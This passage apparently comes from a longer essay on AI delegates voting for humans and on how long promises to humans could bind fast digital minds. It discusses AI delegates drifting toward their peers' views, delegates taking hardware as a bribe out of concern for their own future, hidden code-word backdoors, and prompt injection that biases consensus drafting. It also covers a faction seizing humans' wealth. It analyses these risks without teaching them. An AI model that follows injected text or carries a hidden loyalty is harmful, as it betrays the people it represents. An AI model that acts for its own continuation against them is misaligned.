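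Giving delegates more discretion could produce such one-sided errors. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, had four models vote on behalf of 100 invented Americans. When the models predicted how each person would vote, 59% supported more immigration. When they judged what would be best for each person in the long run, support rose to 92%, closer to the models' own default view. Support for limits on carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%, closer to expert opinion. Discretion therefore helps when the model is right, but on questions of value it replaces the voter's judgement with the model's.

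### Trials in bargaining

Zhu and colleagues had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. In different games, an AI could advise them, criticize their planned offers or act for them. They most often preferred the adviser (44%), and only 19% preferred the delegate. But only access to the delegate clearly raised the groups' total gains, and this result is weaker after correction for multiple comparisons. The underlying AI was the same in all three roles, but people who could change or ignore its proposals often did, and lost some of the benefit. Human review can therefore worsen the deals a good delegate would make, even though it is the main safeguard against a bad one.

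*LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) reports that AIs improved negotiation outcomes while people kept the final say. Pairs negotiated a deal themselves, then each talked to an AI that drafted a new proposal for them to adopt or reject. But these participants could read the whole agreement, and the AIs did not have years to change between meetings.

In *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues mention a successful pilot in which AI models of the people affected voted on how to allocate food. They add that using AI to stand in for people in high-stakes decisions remains controversial.

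### How a delegate could fail

A delegate would spend nearly all its life among digital minds and might come to share their views. If 1% of minds lastingly changed their view on a given question every two subjective years, the illustrative rate used earlier, about 9% of delegates would do so between two weekly meetings. Language-model agents in the simulated towns also behaved differently when they had different neighbours.

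Opponents could also manipulate a delegate. Gudiño-Rosero simulated prompt injection attacks, in which an attacker writes text that changes the behaviour of an AI that reads it. The attackers tried to make an AI drafting a group's consensus statement favour one side. Their success depended partly on how opinion was divided and on the style of argument they used. Bostrom and Shulman warn that an attacker could experiment on one copy of a mind to find its weaknesses and then use them against every other copy. If millions of people relied on the same model, an opponent at k = 1,000 could practise on a copy for 19 subjective years between weekly meetings.

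An opponent could bribe a delegate that cares about its own future by offering it hardware to run on. The delegate's maker might also have given it a hidden loyalty. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman describes an AI that behaves normally until it receives a code word. He thinks it would currently be very hard to be sure that another company's or country's AI had no such flaw.

Even a loyal delegate could do harm by following old instructions. Suppose a farmer tells her delegate to oppose every tax on land. Eleven days later, after thirty subjective years for the delegate, a small land tax might be the only way to pay for her pension. A delegate that obeys will vote against her interests, but one that reinterprets the instruction may drift towards its own opinions. Human representatives face the same choice, and in 1774 Edmund Burke told his voters in Bristol that he owed them his judgement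 as well as his work.

The farmer may also have changed her mind about the tax. Low and colleagues point out that when a user edits an opinion, Habermolt can't distinguish a correction of the agent from a change in the user's views. Shulman also worries that people will ask their AIs to protect their political or religious beliefs from challenge. A delegate that did this would keep its principal from changing her mind.

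### What the safeguards would cost

Frequent resets, like those proposed for digital officials, would stop a delegate's drift from building up. But the other side would remember every negotiation, so after each reset it could reuse any argument that had worked before. The delegate could leave notes for its next version, but if an opponent had misled it, the notes could mislead the next version too. A milder option is to keep the experienced delegate and have a saved earlier version check its most important votes.

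A person could instead have several delegates from different makers. Suppose each of three delegates gets 5% of votes wrong, independently of the others. Deciding by majority would cut wrong votes from 96 a week to about 14. If the principal settled every disagreement herself, even fewer votes would be wrong, but she would have about 270 cases a week and time for only 30. Three delegates would also need three times the hardware.

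Delegates from different makers may not be very independent of each other, either. On Habermolt, opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users had an average similarity of 0.745, on a scale where 1 means identical. Opinions written after an interview on the topic scored 0.649, though there were only 33 of them. Opinions from agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, scored 0.747, although Low and colleagues had expected them to vary more.

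A chain of delegates would narrow the speed gap at each step. The human would supervise a delegate at k = 10, which would supervise one at k = 100, which would supervise one at k = 1,000. Each week, the human would meet a delegate that had lived ten weeks since their last meeting, rather than the 19 years that a delegate at k = 1,000 would have lived. The two slower delegates could supervise full time and would add only 11% to the hardware bill if cost rose in proportion to speed.

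But information has to pass up the chain. If each of the three handovers lost or distorted 5% of what mattered, 14% would be missing or wrong by the time it reached the human. She would also still have only an hour to hear about 19 years of politics. The chain gives her a better-supervised summary, but a mistake by the slowest delegate could still mislead her about everything further down the chain.

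### Do people have to do politics themselves?

Cosmos Institute's *Politics Cannot be Simulated* objects that such projects treat citizens as sources of opinions for a system to collect. On an older view, taking part in politics is also how people learn to govern themselves. Aristotle thought people became just by doing just acts. The French writer Alexis de Tocqueville accepted that juries were slower than judges and made more legal mistakes, but he valued them because they taught ordinary people to take responsibility for a decision. People don't learn this by having a delegate vote for them 1,920 times a week.

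Defenders can reply that representation has always meant letting someone else decide. Few voters read bills, and Cosmos Institute accepts that direct self-rule is impractical in a large modern state. James Madison even thought elected representatives would refine the public's views.

Delegation isn't new, but a member of parliament lives at the same speed as the voters and has to face them every few years. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman suggests holding elections more often if technological change speeds up tenfold or a hundredfold. To match a four-year term at k = 1,000, people would have to reappoint their delegates every 35 hours. A delegate that met weekly with the person it represents would serve the equivalent of nearly five terms between meetings.

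The objection matters for protection as well as for character, because someone who has never argued about property law is unlikely to notice when her delegate gets it wrong. Humans could keep some practice at arguing by debating what instructions to give their delegates. A citizens' assembly that met for three months would last 250 subjective years for the digital minds, so it could set long-term aims but couldn't respond to events.

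### Who would pay?

If an AI cost $1 an hour to run at human speed and cost rose in proportion to speed, a delegate at k = 1,000 would cost about $8.8 million a year. Running it only 1% of the time would cut the cost to $88,000, but something else would have to detect when it was needed. A delegate at k = 125 would cost $1.1 million a year, but opponents at k = 1,000 would think eight times as fast.

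There is little evidence on how people without delegates would fare. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) notes that few studies have examined how an AI agent's ability affects the deals it gets. In the chip game, Zhu and colleagues found that players acting for themselves gained 21.6% more when others used delegates, because the delegates proposed better trades. But those players had chosen not to use the AI. Trading chips can also benefit both sides, unlike most disputes over who owns a farm. In the stock market races, the fastest traders made money at the expense of slower ones.

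Sharing delegates would make them affordable. A million people could run one at full speed for less than $9 each per year. It could defend rights they all had, such as the vote, but it would have little information about any one person's wishes and couldn't take both sides when two of the people it represented disagreed.

A government could provide delegates to everyone, but Lavi considers power the most serious obstacle to her proposal, because only people who already hold power could set up the system, and the system would take that power away from them. Humans would have the best chance of creating public delegates while they still controlled the government. Once they lost control, a digital legislature could weaken the delegates by cutting their budget. At k = 1,000, the legislature could cut the delegates' speed to k = 10 in the morning and hold a subjective year of debates before the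 evening, while each delegate had less than four subjective days to think.

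## How long may a promise to humans bind later generations of digital minds?

Suppose digital minds that run 1,000 times as fast as humans guarantee every living person a home for life. A newborn might live for 80 years, so the guarantee would have to last 80,000 subjective years, more than six times as long as people have farmed. If a political generation lasts thirty subjective years, about 2,700 generations would have to honour a promise that only the first one made. Later generations could reasonably ask why it binds them.

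### Jefferson's nineteen years

Thomas Jefferson raised this question about human generations in September 1789. In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter he wrote in Paris, he held that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". He meant that people may use the land while they are alive but can't leave it burdened with debts for the next generation. Sloan (1993) notes in *The Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living* that the principle was a common one at the time.

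To work out how long a promise may last, Jefferson imagined a generation whose members all turn 21 on the same day and all die 34 years later. At 21 they could bind themselves for 34 years, and at 54 for only one. Because real generations overlap, he used a table of deaths to calculate when half the adults alive at the signing of a contract would be dead, and got 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years. He concluded that every law and constitution expires after 19 years, and that enforcing it any longer is "an act of force, and not of right". Real constitutions also have a half-life of 19 years, but this is a coincidence.

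Jefferson's rule depends on deaths, so it gives strange results for digital minds. If minds had careers of 100 subjective years and their ages were evenly spread, half the signatories would be gone and the promise would expire after 50 subjective years, or 18 calendar days at k = 1,000. If no mind ever died, the promise could last forever. And an owner could cancel any promise overnight by replacing the whole population.

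Treating copies as parties to the promise would close part of this loophole. Bostrom and Shulman note that society already holds people responsible for what their earlier selves did, and suggest that closely related AIs might similarly share rights and responsibilities. If most ems were copies of a few hundred people, as Hanson expects, a promise by those people might then bind most of the population, though it would not bind newly designed minds.

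Jefferson also argued that the power to repeal laws does not leave later generations free, because factions, bribery and unequal representation get in the way. He concluded that it is no substitute for an expiry date. A human veto over repeal would deliberately add another obstacle, so by his reasoning it would make the promise less legitimate, even though it would also make humans safer.

### Madison's reply

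In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, written in February 1790, Madison answered that the living inherit both the land and the improvements the dead made to it, and that these improvements "form a charge against the living who take the benefit of them". For example, a debt from fighting off an invasion can fairly pass to grandchildren who would otherwise have grown up under the invader. Madison thought later generations should not have to pay more than earlier ones had advanced to them, and he admitted that few national debts would meet this test.

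Humans would have given digital minds a great deal, including the first hardware, the writing that AIs learned from and the brains that emulations were copied from. But it is hard to say how much any one mind owes for this. Parents don't usually think their children owe them for being brought into existence, and a mind that its owner created yesterday and will delete tomorrow has benefited little.

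Madison's practical objection applies better to digital minds. He expected that if property laws lapsed every 19 years, people who wanted to revive the old rights would struggle violently with people who wanted new ones, and property would lose value as the date approached. At k = 1,000, 19 subjective years pass in about a week. A house whose title might expire within the week would sell for little more than a week's rent, and digital owners would have the same problem with their own property.

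He also thought that people who don't object to a law can count as having agreed to it. Otherwise, nobody born after a country's founding would have to accept majority rule. But silence is evidence of agreement only from someone who could have objected. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes Emma, an imaginary digital mind much like a human adult. She can't vote or own property, and the company that runs her doesn't let her form political views because they might annoy customers, so her silence isn't evidence that she accepts the rules.

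Letting digital minds vote would make their consent more meaningful, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that some rights could make a takeover easier by giving digital minds more legitimate power.

### Binding oneself and binding others

People still cite the exchange between Jefferson and Madison in arguments about the "dead hand" of the past. Wurman observes in *The Earth Belongs to the Living* that supporters of a "living" US constitution often quote Jefferson's letter. On Madison's view, the constitution is an improvement that creates a debt for later generations.

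Others defend old constitutions as precommitments. In 1979 the political theorist Jon Elster compared them to Ulysses, who told his sailors to tie him to the mast so he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Elster had largely abandoned the comparison by 2000, because the people who write constitutions mostly bind others. Stephen Holmes argued that inherited rules can free later generations as well as restrict them, since people who already have a working election system can use it without having to create one. Jeremy Waldron objected that citizens disagree about rights in good faith, so entrenching one side's view is nothing like a sober man restraining his future madness.

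An em that signs a promise and never dies is more like Ulysses than any human generation is, because it has bound itself rather than its successors. But Ulysses was tied to the mast only while the Sirens sang, whereas after 10,000 subjective years the em might have little in common with the mind that signed.

### When the beneficiaries are still alive

Rule by the dead is objectionable in large part because they can't change their instructions. But if a guarantee of farmland to living humans became absurdly wasteful, those humans could accept something else in exchange or release the digital minds from the promise. A breach could also harm them in ways it couldn't harm the dead, for example if they had sold a business or given up a weapon because they trusted the guarantee.

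Jefferson would not have accepted that a debt binds later generations just because the creditor is still alive. He imagined that two dead French kings had borrowed so much from Genoa that the interest equalled all the rents in France. The lenders might still be alive and unpaid, but he denied that the present generation owed them its land.

His principle helps humans in another way, however. If the earth belongs to the living, it belongs partly to living humans, whatever anybody promised. New digital minds have no more right to kill or evict them than a human baby has to kill or evict its older neighbours. This justifies basic protections, but only the promise itself could justify giving humans a veto or a larger share of wealth than anyone else.

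### Old treaties and old debts

Some very old promises are still in force. In 1648 a Dutch water board issued a bond that pays interest forever. Yale University now owns it and can collect about €11 a year in interest, at half the original rate. At k = 1,000, digital minds would experience a span as long as the bond's whole history in less than five calendar months.

The Treaty of Canandaigua is a more useful precedent because it contained one promise that was easy to keep and another that was hard to keep. The United States still spends $4,500 a year on cloth for the nations that signed in 1794, as the treaty requires, but it broke the treaty's guarantee of Seneca land to build a dam.

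Long-lasting debts can also be unjust. Until 2015, British taxpayers, some of them descendants of enslaved people, were repaying money that the government had borrowed in the 1830s to compensate slave owners. Jefferson's expiry date would have spared them. A narrower remedy in modern treaty law lets a state withdraw from a treaty if circumstances have changed fundamentally in ways nobody foresaw, unless the treaty fixes a boundary. A society at k = 1,000 might be able to invoke this rule every few weeks.

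### Counting minds, calendar years or subjective years

Whether later generations consent also depends on how a society counts them. In one calendar year, 1,000 humans live a total of 1,000 subjective years, while ten digital minds running at k = 1,000 live 10,000. A society could give equal weight to every mind that existed during the year, to every calendar year lived, or to every subjective year lived.

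The table shows the humans' share of the total under each rule. It also shows that share if the owner replaces each digital mind weekly, or uses the same hardware to run 10,000 minds at human speed, assuming that the computing power a mind needs is proportional to its speed.

| What counts | Ten minds all year | Ten minds, replaced weekly | 10,000 minds at k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each mind | 99% | 66% | 9% |
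| Each calendar year lived | 99% | 99% | 9% |
| Each subjective year lived | 9% | 9% | 9% |

Counting minds rewards both turnover and copying. Counting calendar years removes only the reward for turnover. Counting subjective years removes both rewards, but it gives the ten minds ten times the weight of the thousand humans from the start. Counting subjective years also favours anyone who can pay for more speed, as a commenter pointed out in *Ideas wanted*, a LessWrong discussion of democracy among ems.

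The argument for counting subjective years is that fast minds experience more time under each law. Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2014), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether an uploaded criminal's four-year sentence should last four calendar years, which could be millennia for the prisoner, or four subjective years, which could be over in a couple of days. They formulate, without arguing for it, the principle that subjective duration counts when the length of an experience matters in itself. Mogensen doubts this principle. It also applies only to experiences, so it doesn't settle how to count votes. Democracies give a 20-year-old and an 80-year-old one vote each, although the 20-year-old will probably live under a new law for much longer.

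Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a mind might have to share its vote with the copies it makes. This removes the incentive to make copies for votes. But Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, points out that it is hard on copies that want separate lives. Each would have only a small fraction of a vote unless they merged back together, which for them might be like dying.

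No term of office obviously suits both humans and digital minds either. Four calendar years is far too long for digital voters, but four years as they experience them would have humans voting about 250 times a year. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, raise the possibility that humans and artificial persons could live as two peoples under separate constitutions. Each could then keep its own timetable, and changing a promise between them could require the consent of both. But they doubt that the usual reasons for cooperating would hold. The philosopher John Rawls assumed that people have roughly similar powers and need one another, whereas AIs that can copy themselves and live indefinitely might not need humans.

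For promises about resources, need may be a better guide than a fixed number of years. Shulman and Bostrom worry that an equal basic income, shared with a fast-growing digital population, would fall below what a human needs to survive, and that paying humans more would be discrimination. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* answers that many countries pay disabled people extra benefits, and few people consider this unfair to everyone else. But need can also favour digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. In a shortage, saving a human would then take far more energy than saving a digital mind.

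### A ten-thousandth of everything

Shulman and Bostrom's answer is a promise under which each side gives up little and avoids the risk of losing everything. They compare giving all resources to humans, giving all of them to digital minds that are far better at turning resources into well-being, and giving those minds 99.99% and humans 0.01%. For someone who wants the most total well-being, the split is about 99.99% as good as giving the digital minds everything. They think it may be more than 90% as good for ordinary humans as owning everything, because the economy would be so much larger.

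The 90% figure is the weak point, and *Questions about and Objections* complains that the reasoning behind it is never spelled out. The figure probably assumes that extra wealth matters less to people who are already rich, and how much less is important. If each step of tenfold income growth adds the same amount to well-being, humans who keep only a ten-thousandth of the income lose four steps. Four steps are a tenth of the total only if the economy can grow by forty steps, or 10⁴⁰-fold. If well-being levels off at high incomes, far less growth would be enough.

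The promise would also be expensive to keep until the economy had grown far beyond its present size. Today, 0.01% of world output would give each person a little over a dollar a year. The economy would have to grow 10,000-fold for that share to match what humanity now produces, which would take about 200 years if it doubled every 15 years and just over 13 months if it doubled monthly.

Once the economy is that large, the low cost of the promise makes it easier to justify. A digital worker with a 2,000-hour year would earn its share of the cost in twelve minutes, so even a mind that doubts it owes humans anything would have little reason to complain. The low cost also makes the promise easier to keep. Suppose that seizing human wealth carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a civil war that destroyed a fifth of all wealth. The expected loss would be 0.02% of all wealth, twice the 0.01% gained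 by the seizure. If humans held 10%, which Bostrom and Shulman also consider as a possible minimum, the gain would be 500 times the expected loss.

That calculation applies to society as a whole. A faction that owned a millionth of the wealth would become about 100 times richer by taking the humans' share, while everyone else would have little to gain by stopping it. So even if the humans' share is small, they still need courts that will defend it.

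### Can a small share become an unearned privilege?

A small share of a huge economy may still be a lot per person. If eight billion humans held 0.01% and a million billion digital minds held the rest, the average human would be more than twelve times as rich as the average digital mind. Shulman and Bostrom expect that competition could push digital wages down to subsistence. A mind facing deletion because it can't pay for its hardware could see humans living on an ancient guarantee as idle aristocrats. Jefferson wanted to use his principle to abolish such privileges, including hereditary offices and feudal dues, and he thought compensating the holders was a matter of generosity.

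Shulman and Bostrom take the objection seriously and ask whether favouring humans would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. They suggest testing any arrangement by asking whether people would accept it among humans in a similar position. Many people, they note, already accept supporting expensive minorities such as the elderly, the disabled and the British Royal Family. The comparison with the elderly has the same weakness as Hanson's hope about retirees, since no digital mind expects to become human. The Royal Family is a closer match for how digital minds would see humans, but many Britons would like to abolish the monarchy.

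One way to avoid resentment would be to create digital minds that want to keep the promise. Shulman and Bostrom cautiously defend this because programmers have to give a new mind some preferences and might need to intervene only slightly to add this one. But Bostrom and Shulman warn that engineered consent is a poor safeguard. Designing minds to approve of a privilege would make it more secure but no fairer.

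Limiting the promise to people alive when it was made would answer more of the objection. They gave something up because they relied on it, and the burden would end when they died. A promise to all their descendants would be much closer to a hereditary title. Children born later would still have the basic claims of any living person, but they would need a new agreement for anything more. A promise limited to lifetimes might still last very long, since Bostrom and Shulman think advanced AI could give humans extreme longevity. A fixed term, such as 120 calendar years, would avoid that problem, but at k = 1,000 it would still bind digital minds for 120,000 subjective years.
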